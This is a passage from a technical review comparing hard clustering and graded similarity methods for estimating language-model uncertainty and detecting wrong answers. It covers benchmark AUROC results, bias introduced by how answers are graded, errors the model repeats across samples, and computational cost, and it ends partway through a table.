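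That explains why a changed fact still scored 0.45 after training. If "1913" had a similarity of 0.45 to the other answers, the Titanic question would score 0.208 and the even split 0.322, so the ranking would be right again. The margin is smaller for bare answers, since a correct full sentence and the matching reference averaged only 0.57. These test pairs also came from a different part of the same question collection as the training data, so results may be worse on other questions.

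When Hoche and colleagues replaced wrong answers to the same question with answers to other questions, AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.705, because the encoder could distinguish those answers by topic alone. Leaving out the question reduced AUROC only to 0.742.

In 232 correct answers that contained the reference answer exactly once, the token with the greatest weight in the answer's vector was part of that reference 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a randomly chosen token. This is good evidence that the encoder had learned to focus on the fact asked for.

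However, the labels came from judgements of correctness, which are not quite the same as judgements of equivalence. Two correct answers to "Name a piece by Beethoven" can name different works, so they should not be treated as equivalent. The labels also depend on how much detail the judge requires. If the judge accepts both "1912" and "April 1912", the encoder learns to ignore the month, even when a user needs it.

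The encoder was never trained on two wrong answers as a matching pair, so it might have learned to group right answers and scatter wrong ones. If a model gave the wrong answer "1913" ten times in different words, such an encoder would rate the answers as dissimilar even though they agree. This would improve error detection, but the score would no longer measure agreement.

Hoche and colleagues tested a single pair of false sentences that agree. "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France" had a similarity of 0.980, almost the same as the 0.975 for the equivalent sentences about Paris. The two Madrid sentences use exactly the same words, so the test provides little evidence about wrong answers that agree but are phrased differently.

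Their results for questions about images are some indirect evidence that training does more than teach the encoder which answers tend to be right. The encoder receives the question and the answer but not the image, so it often lacks the information needed to identify the right answer. Training it still raised AUROC on all three image datasets, by an average of 0.055. The average gain on the three text datasets was about twice as large. The difference could mean that the encoder had learned something about which answers tend to be right, or that the text questions were more like its training data.

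### Hard and graded rules with the same encoder

The main experiment in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* tested six models on three of six datasets each, which gave 18 combinations. The researchers kept the existing aggregation rules and changed only the comparison function, as Bouchard and colleagues had done when they clustered computer code by behaviour. The encoder's training data included nothing from the test models or datasets, and a different language model labelled the test answers.

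The new encoder improved AUROC in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best average AUROC rose from 0.68 with off-the-shelf comparison functions to 0.76 with the trained encoder. Of the six exceptions, three involved kernel language entropy on one image dataset, and three involved a token-level score that used the encoder only to weight words.

The same results allow a direct test of hard against graded aggregation, because both kinds of rule used the same encoder. The table gives the average AUROC over the 18 combinations:

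| Aggregation rule | NLI | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Von Neumann entropy of the cosines | – | 0.759 |

With the trained encoder, all three graded rules did better than both hard ones in all 18 combinations, by about 0.03 on average. With NLI, the average advantage was about 0.07, so grading made more difference when the comparison function was worse. The graded rules kept about the same advantage when the researchers labelled each question by the majority of its 20 sampled answers instead of one greedy answer.

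But the hard rules had to turn the cosines into yes or no, and the researchers fixed the cut-off at 0.5 without tuning it. They then tried others for discrete semantic entropy:

| Cut-off | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.656 | 0.693 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.751 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the hard rule's AUROC was less than 0.01 below those of the graded rules and still rising. Most of the advantage of grading therefore came from the hard rule's poor cut-off. But finding a better cut-off requires labelled answers, whereas the von Neumann entropy of the cosines needs no cut-off and reached 0.759, so the gap of 0.03 is more realistic for a developer without labelled data.

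The comparison function mattered more than whether the rule was hard or graded. Replacing NLI with the trained encoder raised the hard rules' scores by more than 0.11 and the kernel rules' scores by 0.07 to 0.08.

These gains may depend on the prompts, which put no limit on the length or form of the answers. NLI is more likely to separate equivalent answers when they are longer. On one text dataset, semantic entropy with NLI had an average AUROC of 0.488, slightly worse than chance, and the trained encoder raised it to 0.719.

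The untrained sentence encoder, which gave contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91, still achieved an average AUROC of 0.679 with the von Neumann rule, about as good as kernel language entropy with NLI. A comparison function can therefore judge individual pairs poorly and still help rank questions. If a model's answers vary more when it is wrong, even a measure of wording will reflect some of that variation.

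### When only near-identical answers count

Sankalpana and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding model, without further training, to supply the edge weights for kernel language entropy. Their method converts each answer to lowercase, removes punctuation, adds the question and computes an embedding. The weight between two answers with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

$$w = \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

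The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how close two vectors must be to count as similar. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is $c$, the formula becomes $\exp(-(1-c)/\sigma^2)$.

The researchers tested six 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 on five datasets, with 400 questions from each. These models are far behind current ones. Averaged over the 30 settings, the new method had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy, 0.790 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.766 for kernel language entropy with NLI. The new method had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in half of the settings. On AUARC, it did better in 15 settings, tied in three and did worse in 12. Embeddings therefore worked well in place of NLI within the kernel method, but graded scores showed no real advantage over hard clusters.

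Even the tie depended on the bandwidth. Sankalpana and colleagues tried seven values from 0.1 to 0.7, and 0.1 was best for all six models. The table shows the edge weights, assuming vectors of length 1, and the average AUROC for three of these values:

| | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at cosine 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Weight at cosine 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
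| Weight at cosine 0.90 | 0.00005 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Average AUROC | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The bandwidth was chosen on the same data used for the final comparison, which favours the method. With the second-narrowest bandwidth, 0.2, the method would have fallen behind semantic entropy. The narrowest bandwidth tried was also the best, so a narrower one might have done better.

At $\sigma = 0.1$, the graph is close to a set of hard clusters. Identical strings get a weight of 1, answers with a cosine of 0.99 get just over a third, and answers with a cosine of 0.95 or less get almost nothing. For cosines near 1, this bandwidth has almost the same effect as raising the cosine to a power of 100. Cheng and Vlachos found something similar in translation, where the best setting used a power of about 150 or more.

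One explanation is that short factual answers are rarely partly right. For example, "Laplace" is wrong if the answer is "Kolmogorov". Most correct answers are also short enough to repeat word for word, so counting near-identical strings finds much of the real agreement.

The other explanation is that the embedding model puts its similarity scores in a small range. If nearly all answers to the same question have a cosine similarity above 0.8, a wide bandwidth treats them all as similar, and only a narrow one can separate them. Adding the question to every answer makes this worse, because the texts then share most of their words even when the answers differ. If this explanation is right, the narrow bandwidth corrects for the embedding model and doesn't show that related answers should get no credit for similarity.

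The trained encoder of Hoche and colleagues produces a wider spread of similarities, and a stricter cut-off still improved its hard clusters. This gives some support to the first explanation, although the von Neumann rule did slightly better with the same cosines and no sharpening. Both explanations may be partly right. Neither gives reason to think that embeddings help with short answers because they recognise loosely related meanings.

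The new method did worst relative to semantic entropy on SVAMP, the one of the five datasets made up of simple arithmetic problems with numbers as answers. It scored lower than semantic entropy with all six models, by 0.025 on average, and never scored higher than kernel language entropy with NLI. Most of the individual differences were within the reported margins of error, but they were all in the same direction. A plausible explanation is that two different numbers after the same long question might have a cosine of 0.99, in which case a narrow bandwidth can't help. This is unconfirmed because Sankalpana and colleagues didn't report the similarities between those answers.

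### One wrong fact in a long answer

The longer an answer is, the less one fact affects its embedding. Many encoders average the vectors of all the tokens in a text. Suppose every token contributes an independent vector of the same length, and two answers differ in one token. Their cosine similarity is 0.95 if each has 20 tokens and 0.99 if each has 100. Real encoders adjust each token's vector to its context, so the numbers will differ, but shared text still tends to outweigh a single wrong date.

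In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) studied the related task of checking whether a response is faithful to a source document. He set each method's threshold to catch about 95% of unfaithful responses, then counted how many faithful ones it flagged by mistake. When the unfaithful responses were answers taken from other questions, his combined score, which used embeddings, NLI and token similarity, flagged no faithful responses.

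When the errors were subtle factual ones written by ChatGPT, the same score flagged every faithful response. Embeddings alone and a single NLI model did too, even when the embeddings came from a larger commercial model. A combination of NLI models flagged 57% of faithful responses. GPT-4o mini, asked to judge faithfulness directly, flagged 7% of them, but it caught only 67% of the unfaithful responses. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still have flagged about 78% of faithful responses at that lower detection rate.

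He compared responses with documents, while uncertainty methods compare sampled answers with each other. Sampling helps because a model that is guessing a date may give a different one each time. But the comparison function has to detect that difference, and the test suggests that embeddings and ordinary NLI models often miss small factual changes in otherwise similar text.

One solution is to split the text into single claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies. According to *SeSE*, a language model then writes several questions that each claim could answer, and the original model generates new answers to them. The claim's score is the average entropy over those questions. A date in a biography thus becomes the whole answer to a short question, so the surrounding text can't obscure disagreement about it.

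Another solution is to ask a language model directly about agreement. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a model the question and two answers and asks whether they give the same answer to the question. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It is graded, but it measures agreement on what the user asked, so related topics or similar wording should affect it less. For "1912" and "1913", a score of 0.1 would mean that the model assigns a 10% probability to their being the same answer.

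Such a score can still be wrong. The paper checks its groups by counting how often one group contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't. This is a sensible test for false merges, because a group containing both "1912" and "1913" would fail it. But it can't detect false splits or show whether two wrong answers in the same group agree.

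## Do graded scores detect errors better?

The only way to find out whether grading catches more errors is to test it on questions with known answers, because a comparison function can misjudge individual pairs of answers and still help to rank questions. The two main studies that tested this disagree. Nikitin and colleagues found that kernel language entropy clearly beat semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues used the same five question sets and found that the default form of kernel language entropy did no better than discrete semantic entropy, although their own graded score did better.

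### Kernel language entropy in 60 settings

Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, each with and without instruction tuning. The questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), Google searches (Natural Questions) and simple arithmetic (SVAMP). They left out the accompanying passages for all but the arithmetic problems, because the passages make the tasks too easy. For each of the 60 combinations of model and question set, they sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and one more at 0.1. Llama 3 8B Instruct then compared the answer sampled at 0.1 with the reference answer.

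Both methods used the same sampled answers and the same NLI model, so any difference came from what each did with the NLI labels. The table gives AUROC for the largest two models:

| Question set | Llama 2 70B Chat, semantic entropy | Llama 2 70B Chat, heat kernel | Falcon 40B Instruct, semantic entropy | Falcon 40B Instruct, heat kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
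| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The average gain was 0.09 for Llama and 0.04 for Falcon. Most of the reported margins are about ±0.03, so the smaller differences mean little individually. AUARC also rose on every set for Llama, by 0.02 to 0.08.

The biggest gains were on arithmetic, which is odd because a wrong number gets no partial credit. One possible reason is that hard clustering treats a neutral label the same as a contradiction. If the NLI model labels "5" and "5 apples are left" neutral but "5" and "7" contradictory, the kernel gives the two pairs different scores, while hard clustering separates the answers in both pairs. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the gain down by label.

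P(True) is a baseline that asks the model whether its own answer is true, without comparing answers. For Llama 2 70B Chat, it averaged 0.77, close to the kernel's 0.79 and well above semantic entropy's 0.70. For Falcon, it averaged 0.74, slightly below semantic entropy.

Nikitin and colleagues base their main claim on how often one method beat another across the 60 settings. They argue that the margin of error in a single setting depends more on the model and the questions than on the method. By their test, a method must win about 37 settings (62%) for the result to be significant at the 5% level. They report that both of their recommended kernels outperformed the baselines. The test treats the settings as 60 independent coin tosses, but the settings share five question sets and three model families, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

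### Brief answers from six models

Nguyen and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They also sampled ten answers per question, but their prompt contained five worked examples and asked for answers "as briefly as possible". The table shows AUROC averaged over the five question sets. The degree score is the average dissimilarity between answers, measured with an NLI model. The last column is a baseline that averages the word overlap between answers.

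| Model | Discrete semantic entropy | Heat kernel | Degree score | Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
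| Mistral Nemo | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The study's own score, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, had an AUROC one to four points higher than discrete semantic entropy. The heat kernel matched discrete semantic entropy on two models and scored one to three points lower on the other four. The degree score did no better than discrete semantic entropy either, so in this study using graded scores from an NLI model was not enough to improve AUROC.

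The kernel method looks better in two other comparisons. The version that mixes the heat kernel with the cluster probabilities beat semantic entropy by one point on all six models. On AUARC, the plain heat kernel matched or beat discrete semantic entropy on five of the six models, and the mixed version was best or tied for best on four.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used the same question sets and number of samples, and included Llama 2 7B and 13B. They differed mainly in the length of the answers, how the answers were graded and the size of the largest models.

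Answer length probably affects how much graded scores help. Nikitin and colleagues describe their task as complex free-form generation and attribute their gains to answers that are similar but not strictly equal, which semantic entropy puts in separate clusters. The answers in the other study averaged under five words wherever it reports their length. Answers that short have fewer optional details, so there are fewer false splits for a graded score to correct.

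Answer length may also be why kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* but not in the tests by Raveendran and colleagues. However, the heat kernel lost by the most on Phi-3-mini among the six models, which doesn't fit this explanation because Phi-3-mini gave longer answers than Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 2 7B.

The kernel may also do some harm on short answers, because giving neutral pairs half credit can make a model that is guessing names look more certain than it should.

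### Word overlap as both score and grade

The grading is a more serious problem for Nguyen and colleagues' results. Their score measured the similarity of two answers with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order. They also graded answers to questions by word overlap, counting an answer as right if its F1 score against the reference was at least 50%. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

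Mistakes in grading are not always a problem. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers graded right really are right, a share $b$ of those graded wrong really are wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.75 becomes 0.70. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods doesn't change.

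If grading mistakes depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, they systematically distort AUROC and can rank the wrong method first. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves this.

Word overlap can create a shared bias in both directions:

- If the reference is "1912" and the model answers "The Titanic sank in April 1912", the F1 score is about 0.3, so the answer counts as wrong. A model that answers in sentences also varies its wording more, so a score based on word overlap reports high uncertainty. It gets credit for detecting an error that didn't happen, while an NLI model that recognised the paraphrases would lose credit.
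- If the reference is "The Titanic sank in 1912" and the model answers "The Titanic sank in 1913", the F1 score is about 0.8, so the wrong answer counts as right. Samples that alternate between the two sentences also overlap heavily. The score then gets credit for low uncertainty about a wrong answer.

The gains from Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy were largest for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini and smallest for Llama 2 7B, which gave shorter answers than those two. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to semantic entropy's trouble with longer answers. But a bias toward scoring longer answers as more uncertain would produce the same pattern, since longer answers are also more likely to fail the F1 test.

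They tested other similarity functions, but only with Phi-3-mini on summarisation and translation. The table shows PRR. BERTScore, the second measure of quality, compares the embeddings of individual words in the output with those in a reference text.

| Task and quality measure | Discrete semantic entropy | Their score with NLI | Their score with embeddings | Their score with word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
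| Summarisation, ROUGE-L | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Summarisation, BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Translation, ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Translation, BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first two columns contain the paper's best evidence for grading. Both use the same NLI model, and the graded score does better in every row, by 0.20 in one. A shared bias toward word overlap can't easily explain the difference.

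The additional gain from using word overlap as the similarity is harder to interpret. On summarisation, it remained when outputs were graded with BERTScore instead of ROUGE-L, which suggests that it did not come only from matching the ROUGE-L grades. But BERTScore also tends to be higher when texts share words, and both metrics measure how closely a summary resembles a reference, not whether it is true. In the tests of *CoCoA*, summaries were graded by how well the source document supported them, and the average dissimilarity between outputs was almost useless for two of the three models.

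The paper's results at different values of the temperature $\tau$ raise another doubt. At $\tau = 100$, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy should rank questions almost exactly as a plain average of its similarities does. The average-overlap baseline also uses ROUGE-L, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so the two should score nearly the same if they compute the same overlaps on the same answers. But the new score reached 0.830 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.834 for Phi-3-mini, while the baseline reached 0.79 and 0.75. The gap must come from something other than the formula, perhaps from how the programs prepare the text. For Phi-3-mini, the gap is twice as large as the new score's lead over discrete semantic entropy.

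### How the grader can change the winner

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that whether hard or graded scores detect errors better can depend on how answers are marked for correctness. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question sets and marked the same answers twice, once by whether their ROUGE-L score reached 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge.

One of the scores was EigenScore, which turns the model's internal states for each sampled answer into vectors and measures how spread out they are. It is a graded score because it never decides whether two answers mean the same. The table gives average AUROC:

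| Model and prompt | Semantic entropy, graded by ROUGE-L | EigenScore, graded by ROUGE-L | Semantic entropy, graded by GPT-4o mini | EigenScore, graded by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.751 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.686 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.712 | 0.656 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.694 |

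EigenScore beat the other score in every row when ROUGE-L graded the answers and lost in every row when GPT-4o mini did. With five examples in the prompt, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, changing the grader shifted the difference between the two scores by more than 0.04. Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy's lead over discrete semantic entropy was no larger than that shift on any model. The lead might disappear under a better grader, but this comparison doesn't prove that it would, because EigenScore is computed from internal states rather than words.

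The likely cause is answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. ROUGE-L graded answers of more than 100 tokens as wrong regardless of content, so a score that rises with length will agree with it.

Human annotators also checked 200 of the answers. GPT-4o mini's agreement score with them was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the difference on ordinary answers is probably smaller. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of grading on 450 answers and reached a similar conclusion. The two methods that agreed best with people were a language model given the question and the reference answer, and AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency.

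The two papers differ on whether answer length is a real sign of error. Santilli and colleagues found that length detected errors well when answers were graded by word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when a language model judged them. *The Illusion of Progress* also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge, yet the average length of the sampled answers still reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy. A graded score could therefore detect some errors because wrong answers are longer, even if it measures meaning poorly.

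These problems are less of a concern for Nikitin and colleagues' results, because a language model judged whether the answers were correct. The judge, Llama 3 8B, is small, but its mistakes would favour the kernel only if they depended on how varied the sampled answers were. Hoche and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, and their graded rules beat hard clusters by about 0.07 with the NLI model. These two studies are better evidence for graded similarity than results that rely on word overlap to judge correctness. Liang and colleagues point out that papers often don't state their standard of correctness and then compare results obtained under different standards.

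### Independent benchmarks

Benchmarks whose authors are not promoting a particular score can help, although they omit some of the disputed methods. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared methods within a single software library. Nguyen and colleagues describe SAR, the score that lets similar answers share probability, as the previous leader on that benchmark, but note that its results there worsened as outputs got longer.

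*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. It sampled five answers per question, gave every method the same samples and used GPT-4o mini to grade the answers. The table shows AUROC for some of the methods, averaged here over Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer, and perplexity uses only the main answer's token probabilities.

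| Method | Questions | Maths | Code | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| SAR | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Average word overlap | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy scored below SAR and average word overlap on question answering for all four models, usually by two to five points, and was far behind on maths. The models wrote out their working on the maths problems, so a yes-or-no equivalence test would probably put nearly every solution in its own cluster, even when the final answers agreed. This supports using graded similarity for long outputs, but extracting the final answers and clustering those might work just as well.

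The results don't isolate the effect of grading, because most of these methods differ from semantic entropy in both comparison function and aggregation rule. The benchmark also leaves out kernel language entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy. Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, beat every sampling-based score on questions for all four models, so the choice between hard and graded similarity may matter less than whether to compare samples at all.

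Many averages in the benchmark's main table are close to 0.5, but none is below it. Chance alone should have put some of the weakest methods slightly below 0.5, so the researchers may have reversed scores that pointed the wrong way. If so, the weakest results may look better than they would in practice, where nobody knows in advance which scores to reverse.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and found that semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of what an uncertainty score should show. A graded measure of how many claims the samples shared ranked answers in the right direction, with an AUROC of 0.64. This is weak evidence against hard clusters, because the 600 answers came from three subject areas whose error rates differed by a factor of up to 37, and pooling them could itself have caused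 the reversal.

The models in all these comparisons are old or small by current standards. Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023, and the newest models that Nguyen and colleagues tested date from 2024. Qwen3 is from 2025, but the versions in the benchmark are small. None of these studies includes a frontier model from 2026, so the results may not carry over to newer models. Newer models tend to write longer answers, which should increase the benefit of grading. But if more of their errors recur across samples, every score based on disagreement will detect errors less reliably.

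### Errors that every sample repeats

Grading can't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the samples don't disagree. Ten answers of "1913" and ten of "1912" produce identical similarity matrices, so any score computed only from the matrix is the same for both sets.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 further samples are all wrong and an NLI model judges all 16 equivalent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.461 on these errors in the 2025 study, compared with 0.882 on all other errors.

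The first figure is below chance, but that follows almost directly from the definition. Ten equivalent answers get the lowest possible discrete score, zero, so a right answer can only tie with that score or exceed it. AUROC counts a tie as half, so here it equals half the share of right answers that also score zero, which can't be above 0.5.

AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so the two kinds of error combine simply. If a share $s$ of all errors is self-consistent, and both figures use the same set of right answers, the overall value is

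$$AUROC = (1 - s) \times 0.882 + s \times 0.461$$

This gives an overall AUROC of 0.84 if a tenth of the errors are self-consistent, 0.76 if three tenths are and 0.67 if half are. A better score also helps less as the share of self-consistent errors grows. If grading raised the AUROC for the other errors by 0.04, the overall AUROC would rise by 0.036 when a tenth of the errors are self-consistent but only by 0.02 when half are.

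Larger models don't seem to avoid repeating the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that these self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. It also cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 answered hard multiple-choice science questions up to 50 times each. When more than 80% of the answers agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. Even a perfect similarity measure wouldn't help on multiple-choice questions, because counting the letters already shows how much the answers agree. The paper itself finds that reasoning before answering makes errors more consistent.

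Answers that an NLI model classifies as equivalent can differ in wording, and a graded score will reflect those differences. If models varied their wording more when repeating a wrong answer than when repeating a correct one, graded scores could detect some of these consistent errors.

Detecting the remaining errors requires information that the sampled texts don't contain. Chejarla found that a second model can supply some of it, because it often makes different mistakes. The first model's internal states are another source. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a maths question, but its internal state resembled states that the researchers associate with uncertainty. In tests by Li and colleagues, a classifier trained on internal states reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on questions, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy.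 The classifier had to be trained on answers labelled right or wrong, which semantic entropy and most graded scores don't need.

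## What graded scores cost to run, tune and interpret

Graded scores take about as long to compute as semantic entropy when both use the same NLI model, and they can be much faster with embeddings. But they have their own settings to tune, and their values are harder to explain to a user.

### Comparing ten answers

Ten answers form 45 pairs. An NLI model processes each pair once in each direction, so a full similarity matrix takes 90 passes. Greedy clustering often needs fewer. If all ten answers match, each of the nine later answers needs one comparison in both directions, or 18 passes in total. If no two answers match, the algorithm compares every pair, which also takes 90 passes. An embedding model processes each answer once, and comparing the pairs then takes only quick vector arithmetic.

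| Comparison | Passes for 10 answers | Passes for 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full NLI matrix | 90 | 380 |
| Greedy NLI clustering | 18–90 | 38–380 |
| Embedding model | 10 | 20 |

A program can save passes by comparing only the distinct strings among the answers. The ten Titanic answers contain three distinct strings, so six NLI passes or three embeddings are enough. This helps much less with long answers, which rarely repeat word for word.

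*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* reports the time needed to process 20 answers to one question, not counting the time to generate them:

| Aggregation rule | NLI | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 1.11 s | 0.03 s |
| Semantic entropy | 1.18 s | 0.03 s |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 1.21 s | 0.04 s |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn kernel | 1.23 s | 0.04 s |

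Replacing NLI with the encoder made the calculation about 30 times faster, while the choice between hard and graded rules made little difference to speed. The encoder needs fewer passes, which explains at most a 19-fold speedup. The rest is probably because the NLI model is larger and reads two answers at a time.

### Why the eigenvalues cost almost nothing

Kernel language entropy requires an eigenvalue calculation for each question, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of answers to that question. Nguyen and colleagues object that this cubic growth makes the method impractical on a large scale. But with a fixed number of answers per question, total computation grows only in proportion to the number of questions.

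For ten answers, the number of answers cubed is 1,000. At a generous 25 operations per unit, the kernel and its entropy take 25,000 operations. An NLI model with 300 million parameters needs about 600 million operations per token. If a pair of answers and the question total 40 tokens, one pass takes 24 billion operations, and the 90 passes needed to compare every pair in both directions take about 2 trillion. The eigenvalue step adds roughly a hundred-millionth to that.

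Nikitin and colleagues also call this computation negligible next to the model passes. They say KLE-c, the version that builds a graph of clusters, takes less compute because its kernel is smaller. But the smaller kernel mainly reduces this already negligible computation, and KLE-c still needs an NLI result for every pair of answers in different clusters.

### When generating the answers costs more

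Sampling five to ten answers costs five to ten times as much as generating one, as Kossen and colleagues point out. Whether this exceeds the cost of comparing them depends on the model and the length of its output. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. For a question of 15 tokens and ten answers of five tokens each, the approximate totals are:

| Step | Trillions of operations |
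|---|---|
| Comparing all pairs with the NLI model | 2 |
| Generating with 7 billion parameters | 0.9 |
| Generating with 70 billion parameters | 9 |
| Generating with 70 billion parameters, after 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer | 1,400 |

Generation therefore takes most of the arithmetic for large models, especially those that reason before answering, because only the final answers need comparing. With a small model and very short answers, the comparisons can take more arithmetic than generation. These counts understate the time that generation takes, since a model writes its tokens one after another but an NLI model can process many pairs at once.

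Comparing answers can also take more computation than generating them if a large language model does the comparing. If the same 70-billion-parameter model judged each of the 45 pairs once, it would need about 250 trillion operations, almost 30 times as many as it needs to generate the short answers.

Published running times don't show how long one graded score takes to compute. Nikitin and colleagues needed one to seven hours to generate the answers for each experimental scenario and about four more to evaluate them. But the evaluation covered many different settings, so computing one score would take much less time.

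### Getting by with fewer samples

Nguyen and colleagues found that drawing more samples from Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD improved the AUROC of their score, but at low sampling temperatures the improvement levelled off at about ten samples.

Kossen and colleagues avoid repeated sampling at the time of use by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. To label the training data, they sample ten answers to each question, compute discrete semantic entropy, and split the scores into high and low. The probe learns to predict whether the score is high or low, using the state either at the end of a single answer or before the model starts writing.

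The probe can be trained without labelling answers as right or wrong. On new tasks, it detected errors better than probes trained directly on correctness, but not as well as sampling-based methods. It needs access to the model's internal states, which many commercial services don't provide. A probe could be trained the same way to predict a graded score, and Vashurin and colleagues did something similar when they trained a network to predict average dissimilarity.

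A trained encoder can also improve a score based on one answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* starts from token entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about each next token, averaged over the answer. It then gives more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the encoder's vector, which tend to be the ones that state the key fact. This raised average AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678, about the same as kernel language entropy reached with NLI and 20 samples (0.677). But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.699. With the same encoder and 20 samples, the best graded score averaged 0.759, so sampling still improved detection considerably.

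More recent work tries to make each sample more informative. Hoche and colleagues cite *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2026) as an example of reducing the computation needed for sampling. Steering a model towards different answers reveals rare meanings sooner, but it also changes how often each meaning appears, so these frequencies no longer estimate the model's own probabilities unless the method corrects for the steering.

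### Which settings matter

Graded methods replace the equivalence cut-off with other settings. Kernel language entropy has a diffusion time, embedding graphs have a bandwidth, and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy has a temperature $\tau$. All of them also depend on the comparison function. The table shows how much AUROC changed when researchers varied one setting at a time:

| Setting | Values tried | Range of average AUROC |
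|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for hard clusters, trained encoder | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.656–0.751 |
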